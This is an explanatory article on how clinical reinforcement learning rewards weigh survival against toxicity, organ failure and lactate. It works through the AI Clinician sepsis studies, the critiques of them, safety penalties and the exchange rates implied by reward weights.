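# How clinical reinforcement learning trades off survival against toxicity in its rewards

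## How a treatment problem becomes a reward to maximize

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. Without being told which action is correct, the program searches for a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time, including reward that arrives long after the action that earned it. This suits medicine, where doctors repeatedly adjust treatment as a patient changes. Researchers have tried the method on intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), on chemotherapy schedules and on insulin doses. All of these treatments can do harm, so before the program can learn, researchers must set numerical weights for death, organ damage and side effects relative to one another. Those weights influence which treatment the program recommends.

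### One patient, three decisions

In an invented example, a patient arrives in intensive care with a severe infection and dangerously low blood pressure. Every four hours a doctor sets the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The *state* describes the patient at each decision. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) lists what it usually includes, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results, fluid balance and severity scores. The *action* is the dose. The *policy* is the rule for choosing a treatment in each state. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) formally defines a policy as assigning a probability to every available action, so it need not always pick the same dose for the same state.

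Now suppose the reward is −1 for each toxic event, +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. At the first decision, the doctor gives a high dose. Blood pressure recovers, but the drug sets off an abnormal heart rhythm, so the reward is −1. At the second, the doctor halves the dose, and the next four hours pass without a toxic event, so the reward is 0. At the third, the doctor stops the drug, and the patient recovers and leaves the unit, which earns +15. The −1 is called an *intermediate reward* because it comes during treatment, and the +15 is called a *terminal reward* because it comes once, at the end.

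The *return* adds these up:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows decision $t$, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the patient's return is −1 + 0 + 0.9801 × 15, or 13.70. If the patient had died at the end, the return would have been −15.70.

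The same policy can lead to different courses of treatment, so the program maximizes the average return. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. If 8 in 10 patients like this one survive, and each has the one toxic event, the value at the start is −1 + 0.9801 × (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15), or 7.82. The difference between reward and value matters here because, as *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* points out, the best action may be one whose benefit does not appear for several steps. A program with $\gamma = 0$ would count only the first dose's immediate reward of −1 and withhold the drug.

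### Why medicine has no ready-made reward

A hospital stay has several results that arrive at different times, unlike a chess game, which ends in one result that both players accept. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) finds a problem with each obvious candidate for a single score. Death is important but gives the program very little to learn from, since it happens at most once per patient. Rewarding short stays can encourage sending people home too early. Rewarding adherence counts a patient as a success for taking a drug that may do no good. The last two are *proxy rewards*, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people care about, and a program can maximize a proxy without improving that outcome. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that also chooses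 which blood tests to order. It might learn to skip them, because a test can show evidence of a worsening infection and so lower the reward.

When the only reward is survival, which is known only at the end, learning which of perhaps dozens of doses made the difference takes data from many patients. The common remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards so that learning doesn't depend only on the final outcome. *medR* (2026) compares the three standard reward structures in clinical work: a terminal reward alone (+100 for survival, −100 for death), intermediate rewards alone, and a weighted mixture of the two. It argues that intermediate rewards alone favor short-term stability regardless of whether the patient lives.

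One kind of shaping provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score of the patient's state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the patient moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole course of treatment, the added terms cancel in pairs. If the final state scores zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the patient's initial state, so treatment can't change it. Riachi and colleagues note that no other form of addition carries this guarantee unless the designer knows how patients' states evolve. A shaping term of another form may change which policy is best, in which case it is a judgment about outcomes, even if the designer didn't intend it as one.

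Treatment can also cause harm. In type 2 diabetes, intensive insulin lowers HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding months. It also causes more episodes of hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can end in coma or death (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*). This harm can come within hours, while the benefit builds over months. Laboratory measurements can't determine how many episodes a given improvement in HbA1c is worth.

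### Weights, limits and sets of policies

The reward is usually a *weighted sum*, in which each outcome is multiplied by a weight and the results are added. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* uses about the simplest possible version. Its penalty at each visit is the patient's score on a standard scale of motor symptoms plus a constant $c$ times the number of drugs. One more drug is therefore worth taking only if it lowers the symptom score by at least $c$ points.

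Designers find such constants largely by trial and error, according to Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An engineer guesses the weights, trains the program, looks at what it does, and repeats with new weights until the behavior seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves engineers making trade-offs that belong to the people responsible for the decision. They add that engineers must also guess how a new weight will change the results, since doubling the weight on an outcome does not double the outcome. A single total also hides the reason for a choice, because it can show that one treatment scores 3 points lower than another but not which harm accounts for the difference.

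Phase I cancer trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulates these trials with a reward that includes a penalty for each dose-limiting toxic reaction. The resulting policies put fewer simulated patients above the tolerable dose than standard trial designs did, but also fewer at the right dose. They had the highest total reward in the comparison, but the paper warns that this proves little because the total explicitly rewards lower toxicity.

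A second approach is a *constraint*: maximize one outcome while holding another below a limit. Liu and colleagues write it, for a treatment with $T$ stages, as

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}} \; E^{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^{\mathcal{D}}[R_t] \le \tau_t \ \text{ for every stage } t$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the treatment rule, $Y_t$ the benefit at stage $t$, $R_t$ the harm and $\tau_t$ the limit on it. They prefer this to a weighted sum because weights are subjective and cannot strictly control risk. They tried it on a randomized insulin trial with 1,360 patients in the analysis. With no limits, the learned rule reduced HbA1c by an estimated 1.71 percentage points. With the tightest limits on low-glucose events the figure was 1.47, while events in the first stage fell from 1.04 to 0.84 per four weeks. So about a quarter of a point of HbA1c bought, mainly,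 one fewer episode every twenty weeks. The limit did not remove the subjective choice. Someone still had to pick $\tau_t$, although a doctor may find "at most one episode a month" easier to discuss than a weight.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) cast sepsis treatment in the same form in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), a limit on lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, even improved the reward, apparently by steering the policy away from short-term gains that left patients unstable. But these limits apply to averages, which can stay within bounds even when one patient suffers catastrophic harm. Zhao wants rules on individual actions for such cases, and warns against expressing a hard clinical exclusion only as a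 very large penalty, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it.

The third approach computes a set of policies for different weights and lets doctors or patients, rather than the designer, choose among them. The best such set is the Pareto front, which contains the policies that nobody can improve on one outcome without making another worse. Computing a set may be unnecessary if the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is right that maximizing the expected sum of a single number captures everything we mean by goals. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) reply in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that even where one number is possible in principle, people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Riachi and colleagues also point out that some policies on the Pareto front are not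 the best policy for any weighted sum, so a designer who only adjusts weights will never find them.

### The implied exchange rate

Any weighted sum fixes how much of one outcome the reward gives up for a unit of another. This is its *implied exchange rate*, and one can compute it from the weights even if the designer never thought about it. Take the reward from the three-decision example and leave out discounting. If a policy's patients die with probability $p$ and have $n$ toxic events on average, the expected return is

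$$15(1-p) - 15p - n = 15 - 30p - n$$

With rewards of +15 for survival, −15 for death and −1 for each toxic event, survival and death differ by 30 points, so averting one death offsets 30 toxic events. One more toxic event therefore raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of death by more than 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percentage points. Rewards of +30 and 0, or 0 and −30, would give the same rate, but a reader who sees "+15, −15, −1" may well not notice the 30. The weights also don't define a toxic event. If a day of nausea and permanent heart damage both score −1, they count as equally bad.

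Discounting changes the rate. Toxic events happen along the way and survival comes at the end, so the discount shrinks the 30 more than it shrinks the 1. For an event now and an outcome $k$ steps later, the rate is $30\gamma^k$. The length of a step then matters, which is easy to overlook. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on patient records of up to 80 hours, cut into steps of 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, with $\gamma = 0.99$ for learning throughout. Their own reward counts only survival and has no toxic events to trade. Applied to the reward above, the same settings give:

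| Length of a step | Steps in 80 hours | Toxic events accepted now to avert one death at hour 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 27.1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 24.5 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 20.1 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 13.4 |

Shortening the time step from four hours to one nearly halves the number of toxic events that count as much as one life, even with the same weights. To keep the four-hour exchange rate between lives and toxic events, the designer would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.9975. Sun and Tang also set $\gamma$ to 1 when they evaluated their policies, as is common. With a mixed reward, this would mean training a policy at one exchange rate and evaluating it at another. Discounting also introduces a preference about timing, since later deaths are penalized less. This effect is small over a few steps when the discount factor is close to 1.

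Economists treat $\gamma$ as a fact about preferences, but in reinforcement learning it is often just a tuning parameter, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so its value may not reflect a considered view about present and future health. Designers may lower it for technical reasons. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower value can make learning from limited data more reliable and more cautious. Patients might have their own reasons to change it, and a single value cannot serve all these purposes at once. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the example of a person with type 2 diabetes who wants tight glucose control before an important event and a gentler regime at other times.

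The same arithmetic works for a real reward from a study of pain relief in intensive care. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records of 47,144 stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives every hour. One minimized only pain, and the other minimized both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight on death. Without discounting, the pain term runs from 0 for a painless stay to 1 for maximum pain in every hour, and a death adds 10. They gave death the larger weight so that no relief of pain could make up for a death. That holds when death is certain, but treatment decisions involve risks of death. With these weights, one percentage point of added risk counts the same as raising average pain by a tenth of the scale, so complete relief from maximum pain would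 justify up to ten points of added risk.

Their discount factor of 0.99 per hour weakens the protection further. Viewed from the first hour, the ratio is about 5.8 to one for a 100-hour stay and one to one for a stay of about fifteen days. The choice of ten was also partly technical, because they varied the preference weights along with other settings and selected the final settings by how well the networks fitted held-out data.

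Adding the second term still changed the recommended drugs for the sickest patients, with the joint policy using less opioid and more of the sedative propofol than the pain-only policy. More patients died when clinicians' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and fewer died when doses were closer to the joint policy (−0.316). Patients had less pain when doses were closer to either policy. These are associations in past records, and they can't establish that the pain-only policy would cause more deaths, because it tended toward the opioid-heavy dosing typical of patients with more illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway.

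### Simulators and records

A program can learn from a simulator or from hospital records. Most work on chemotherapy and insulin uses a simulator, a set of equations for how a tumor or blood glucose responds to a drug. The program can try a dose that kills the virtual patient, then start again. Most sepsis researchers have no simulator they trust enough, and they may not experiment on patients this way, so their programs learn from hospital records alone, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The treatment pattern of the clinicians who produced the records, called the *behavior policy*, limits what the program can learn. If doctors always treated severe sepsis aggressively, the records contain no severe case that went untreated, and Riachi and colleagues describe how a program can then fail to learn that withholding treatment is dangerous.

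In a simulator, researchers can test a finished policy by running it on as many virtual patients as they like and counting the deaths and toxic events. The accuracy of the result depends on the simulator's equations. When researchers have only patient records, they have no patients who followed the new policy, so they must estimate its results from patients whose doctors happened to choose similar treatments. This is called off-policy evaluation.

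## The AI Clinician: a sepsis reward that counts only survival

Sepsis develops when the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. In its most severe form, septic shock, intravenous fluids alone can't bring blood pressure back up, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg. They give fluids first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and add a vasopressor if the pressure stays low.

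Too little fluid or vasopressor can leave the organs without enough blood. Excess fluid builds up in the tissues and can contribute to organ failure, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. The right balance is still unsettled. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recent trials favor neither generous nor restrictive fluids in the early hours. Doctors treat similar patients quite differently, and researchers hoped a program could learn from those differences which doses work best.

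### From hospital records to a policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours. Komorowski and colleagues trained this "AI Clinician" on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in eRI, a database from the company Philips.

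The AI Clinician used up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis from each MIMIC-III admission, divided into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. The actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on what doctors had given. Each drug had five dose levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses above zero, which made 25 combinations.

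The team then counted how often patients in a given state, after a given combination, moved to each other state in the next four hours. The counts gave the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$. Two extra states, death and discharge, ended a patient's course. The reward was +100 at the end of the course if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if the patient had died, and 0 at every step before that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a state under a policy $\pi$ that picks one action per state is

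$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$. An algorithm called policy iteration starts from a random policy, computes this value for every state, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until no switch helps.

As a safeguard, the team dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy to doses that doctors had used with some frequency. They later reported that doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often in the other 237.

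The clustering step can change which treatments a model recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They grouped similar sepsis records into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The treatments recommended in the later runs agreed with those from the first run just 26% of the time. The AI Clinician's developers dealt with this by building 500 models from different clusterings and keeping the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. This is a sensible way to pick a model, but it doesn't make the doses any less dependent on the clustering.

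### Survival as the only goal

In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) say they chose 90-day survival as the reward because it "is what matters to patients". Substitutes for survival have a poor record as treatment goals. Randomized trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower blood pressure targets, and the developers cite others in which targeting blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could lead to worse survival. Doctors often give extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, which can damage organs later. Death is also easy to verify, and a program can't earn the reward by making a laboratory result look better.

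Even so, the designers had to decide which deaths to count. The eRI database had no 90-day outcomes, so for that test they used death in hospital. In MIMIC-III, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so roughly two in five of the 90-day deaths came after discharge. A reward based on hospital deaths would give these patients +100. The designers also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. That was reasonable for training, but it removed cases in which doctors had put other goals first.

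Every survivor scores +100, whether they recover fully or leave hospital dependent on dialysis. Suppose that with a low dose 10% of patients die and 5% of the survivors permanently lose kidney function, while with a high dose 9.9% die and 30% of the survivors lose it. Ignoring discounting, the low dose averages 80 points and the high dose 80.2, so the program recommends the high dose. Drug harm counts only if it affects who dies, so under the implied exchange rate no amount of non-fatal injury can offset even the smallest reduction in deaths. Riachi and colleagues point out that a two-valued reward also cannot account for length of stay or the cost of treatment.

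The numbers 100 and −100 have no clinical meaning of their own. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describe an earlier project on blood glucose targets in sepsis that used the same pair, and another on choosing medications that used +15 and −15. As long as survival is the only term, multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but the size matters once the reward has a second term.

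The program receives its reward at the end of the recorded course, which lasts at most 72 hours, so a death on day 5 and a death on day 85 can carry the same penalty despite the discount. The developers chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. Over 18 steps, it shrinks the final reward by about 16% as viewed from the first decision.

Rewarding only survival also makes feedback scarce. Gottesman and colleagues note that up to 20 decisions can share a single outcome, so researchers can often judge only whole sequences of treatment. Few patients received the exact sequence a new policy recommends, so estimates of the policy's value vary widely. They also saw policies learn to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because the records held almost no severe cases that had gone untreated.

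### Less fluid, more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the eRI test, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the learned policy would have given them 30% of the time. The estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below them.

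A value of 84.5 is hard to picture, but Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion. If a share $m$ of patients die and the average course lasts $T$ steps, then

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,(100 - 200m)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 14 steps, the average in the developers' training data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The learned policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. Better dosing of two familiar drugs is very unlikely to prevent nine in ten sepsis deaths, so 84.5 is probably much too high, for reasons that concern the methods of off-policy evaluation.

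The finding about matching doses is also weaker than it sounds. Sicker patients tend to receive more of both drugs and die more often, whatever the policy recommends. The developers also averaged each patient's dose gap over time, so, as they acknowledge in their reply, a patient who first received a liter too much fluid and then a liter too little counted as a perfect match.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the most detailed criticism, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They began with the original paper's result that, in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They then rebuilt the system with 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient they plotted while the patient's mean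 arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours.

Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward. Fluids and vasopressors act quickly on blood pressure but don't cure the infection, so a reward that ignores blood pressure does little to help the program learn what these drugs are for. They feared that the policy would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which they considered harmful. The four-hour steps could make this worse. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the averaged record can show normal pressure and a vasopressor, followed by survival.

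The developers replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy draws only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. This explains the result well, but it also means that the method can rate a policy highly because of which patients remain in the sample. The developers also argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in this way because it recommends plenty of vasopressor, but this shows only that its estimate drew on a different sample. Their objections to the rebuilt system are stronger. That system used a different model and a small, unusually sick group of patients, and the plotted patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggests special circumstances.

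The two sides disagree on medical grounds about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The developers argue that an early low dose can spare patients a harmful volume of fluid, and that most patients given a vasopressor under their policy would get a low dose. They cite a randomized trial in which early vasopressor treatment controlled shock more often. But control of shock is a short-term measure of the kind they decline to put in their reward. Their data can't resolve the disagreement, and they accept that the first model may have learned some wrong decisions.

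The two groups also disagreed about how much the developers had claimed. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* had announced plans for trials in UK hospitals and for a commercial product. A few months later the developers wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. In a registered follow-up, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time in intensive care. The study lists 64 participants, doctors and patients together, far too few to detect a difference in deaths.

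### A penalty for dangerous doses

Some of the developers returned to the reward four years later in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The study borrowed a method from safety engineering, in which designers list a system's hazards and check its behavior against each one. Drawing on expert clinicians and the medical literature, the researchers defined four situations in which a particular dose would be dangerous. They then counted how often doctors had given the dangerous doses in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

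| Dangerous decision | Data points where the situation arose | Share in which doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure (a sign of too little fluid): no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

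The original AI Clinician, whose reward includes none of these hazards, made fewer of these decisions than doctors did in three of the four situations, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that a survival reward doesn't have to produce reckless dosing.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every dangerous decision and trained the policy again. Unlike the shaping terms that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, this penalty depends on the dose and was meant to change the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error because it was enough to alter the recommendations. Survival and death were originally 200 points apart, so each dangerous decision counts as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, and six or seven count about as much as one death. Nobody derived that rate from evidence about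 how much harm these doses do. The penalty is also the same for all four hazards, although an hour of untreated low blood pressure and an extra dose of fluid are unlikely to be equally harmful.

Adding a penalty worth 15 points of mortality risk reduced dangerous recommendations by only about 6%, from 20,079 under the original policy to 18,929 under the retrained one. Doctors had made 21,489 dangerous decisions, 2.2% of all data points, so the retrained policy recommended 12% fewer. The reduction may have been small partly because a model of this kind groups patients into states and makes one recommendation for each group, even if some of its patients are just above a blood pressure cutoff and others are below it.

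The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. Festor and colleagues describe the drop as small and conclude that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance. The two values can't quite support that conclusion, because the 90 includes the penalties and the 99.5 does not. If the whole drop of 9.5 points came from penalties, it would amount to about one dangerous decision for every three patients and no additional deaths. If it all came from deaths, mortality would be almost 5 percentage points higher. Separating the two effects would require scoring both policies on survival alone. None of these values can be read as a mortality rate. The doctors' value in the same comparison was 0, which would mean that half of their patients died, but the actual share in this database was about a fifth.

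Some of the flagged decisions may not have been mistakes. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have been well enough to tolerate it. Doctors also give vasopressors to some patients with bleeding around the brain because those patients need abnormally high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues mention such cases, and add that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them. A fixed penalty still counts these decisions as errors. However, a doctor can read the team's list of hazards and object to a particular line, which isn't possible with a reward that counts only survival.

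### Exact answers from a simplified model

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. The original paper and the safety study relied on statistical estimates of how a policy would perform. The model was ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers had built by applying the AI Clinician's data processing to about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. It has 716 patient states and the same 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician, with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

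In this model, the best possible policy saves 87.5% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. Treatment therefore matters, but at least one patient in eight dies whatever the doses. Gross also found that no policy lets more than 46.7% of patients survive without ever passing through severe organ failure. He defined severe organ failure as a state in the top quarter for the SOFA score, which adds up failure across six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24 (worst).

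These two figures roughly measure what the survival reward leaves out. Under the policy that saves the most lives, at least 40.8% of all patients, or close to half of the survivors, survive after a period of severe organ failure. Many of them may recover completely. But the reward is 1 for each of them, the same as for patients whose organs never failed, so it doesn't favor shortening that period unless doing so also saves lives.

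Gross then trained a neural network on the best policy. During training, a safety layer replaced any dose that fell short of the best achievable survival with a random choice from the doses that reached it, so doses that tied on survival were treated as interchangeable, even if one involved much more drug. The finished network matched the maximum survival of 87.5%. It also put 54% of patients on the highest fluid dose with no vasopressor at some point. This is odd because the AI Clinician, which learned from the same hospital's records and was also rewarded only for survival, preferred less fluid and more vasopressor.

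The probabilities are exact for the model, but not necessarily for patients. The model reduces each patient to one of 716 states and reflects how a single hospital treated sepsis between 2001 and 2012. Its creators warn against using it to guide care. The checker can still expose flaws that a survival figure hides. When Gross tested which inputs the network depended on, the most important one in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network seems to have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, and to rely much less on the patient's condition. That works inside the model, where past doses are correlated with illness, but it could fail with a patient whose earlier doctors had chosen the wrong dose.

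## Sepsis rewards that add organ failure, lactate and drug dose

A reward that counts only survival gives a program no feedback until the end of a patient's course. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used such a reward in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, giving +15 if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and 0 at every earlier step. In a second paper that year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, they added smaller rewards every four hours. Survival was still the goal, but they reasoned that the program should gain points when a patient improves and lose them when a patient gets worse.

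Intermediate rewards also help because survival depends partly on luck. As *medR* points out, a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care, so a program that learns from deaths alone can wrongly treat a dose as helpful or harmful. Rare outcomes also make a finished policy hard to test, according to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024). More frequent rewards help with both problems, but researchers then have to weigh them against survival.

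### The price of organ failure and lactate

Raghu and colleagues trained their program on 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They tracked each patient's condition with the SOFA score and with lactate. The reward for each step before the last was

$$r_t = -0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0] \;-\; 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t) \;-\; 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1}-\text{lactate}_t)$$

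where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A SOFA score that stays the same, unless it is zero, costs 0.025. Each point of increase costs 0.125, and each point of decrease earns 0.125. Rising lactate also costs points and falling lactate earns them, but the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so lactate can't add or remove more than 2 points in one step. At the end, surviving the intensive care stay earns +15 and dying there −15.

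Survival and death are therefore 30 reward points apart. Ignoring discounting, one death counts as much as a SOFA increase of 30 / 0.125 = 240 points. The SOFA scale has only 24 points, and later decreases cancel earlier increases, so even a patient who goes from no organ failure to the worst possible score loses only 3 reward points, equivalent to a 10-percentage-point increase in mortality risk.

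The reward penalizes a rise in lactate much more than a rise in SOFA. If the formula uses the usual unit, mmol/L, a lactate rise of 1 within four hours subtracts 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52 points. This is about the same penalty as for a 12-point rise in SOFA, and is equivalent to about 5 percentage points of mortality risk.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar formula for the first 24 hours of treatment, in two-hour steps. The reward is +25 for surviving the intensive care stay and −25 for dying. The paper raises the weight on a SOFA increase to 1, keeps the weight of 2 on lactate, and subtracts 0.1 times the current SOFA score at every step.

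| Implied exchange rate, without discounting | Raghu and colleagues | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA points of increase that equal one death | 240 | 50 |
| Time at a constant SOFA score of 10 that equals one death | 200 days | about 4 days |
| Lactate rises of 1 mmol/L that equal one death | 20 | 33 |
| SOFA points of increase that equal one such lactate rise | 12 | 1.5 |

The figure of 50 leaves out part of the penalty for organ failure. A SOFA point that a patient gains early and keeps adds a penalty of 1 at once and 0.1 at each later step, or about 2 in total over the day. Around 25 such points equal one death, so a lasting rise across the whole scale counts roughly as much as dying, compared with about a tenth as much under the earlier formula.

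Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and justify their choice only by saying that the intermediate rewards should not eclipse the final one. This explains why they used tanh and kept the weights small, but many other small weights would have met the same condition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried several sets but give no reason for the one they kept. Neither team derives its weights from evidence about how much harm a SOFA point or a rise in lactate does.

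The justification for a weight on SOFA depends on why SOFA is in the reward. Raghu and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the patient's health, and their stated objective is survival. If a rise in SOFA makes death more likely, it already lowers the expected terminal reward, so a separate penalty counts the same deaths twice. If the penalty is only meant to speed up learning, it should not change which policy is best. If organ failure matters in itself, perhaps because some survivors will need dialysis, the penalty belongs in the reward, but someone still has to explain why a death equals 240 SOFA points rather than 50.

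### When added rewards change the best policy

Designers who want only faster learning can keep to shaping terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these terms leave the best policy unchanged. The score $\Phi$, called the *potential*, must be zero when treatment ends, so that the last shaping term subtracts any remaining gain.

Suppose a drug lowers lactate by 1 mmol/L within one step and raises the risk of death by 4 percentage points. Under the formula of Raghu and colleagues, the drop in lactate adds 1.52 points and the higher risk of death subtracts 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, so the program recommends the drug. If lactate had entered the reward as a potential, the 1.52 points would be subtracted again at the end, leaving a net loss of 1.2, and the program would reject the drug.

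There is a simple way to check a formula for this property. Without discounting, potential-based rewards must add up to zero whenever a patient returns to the same state. The three terms give different results:

- **Change in SOFA.** A patient who goes from 10 to 11 and back to 10 loses 0.125 and regains it, so this term passes.
- **Persisting SOFA.** A patient who stays at 10 for two steps loses 0.05, so this term fails. It also makes a stable patient score slightly worse than one who went up to 11 and came back.
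- **Lactate.** If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the program loses 2.00 points and gains 6.09. The patient is back at the original level and the program is 4.09 points ahead, the equivalent of nearly 14 percentage points of mortality risk.

The lactate result comes from the tanh cap, which the designers added to keep the lactate term from having too much influence. The cap limits the penalty for a sudden spike but hardly reduces the reward for a slow recovery. As a side effect, a policy could earn points by causing a spike and then bringing lactate down slowly. It is unknown whether any trained policy has done this, and doctors' records may contain few examples to learn it from.

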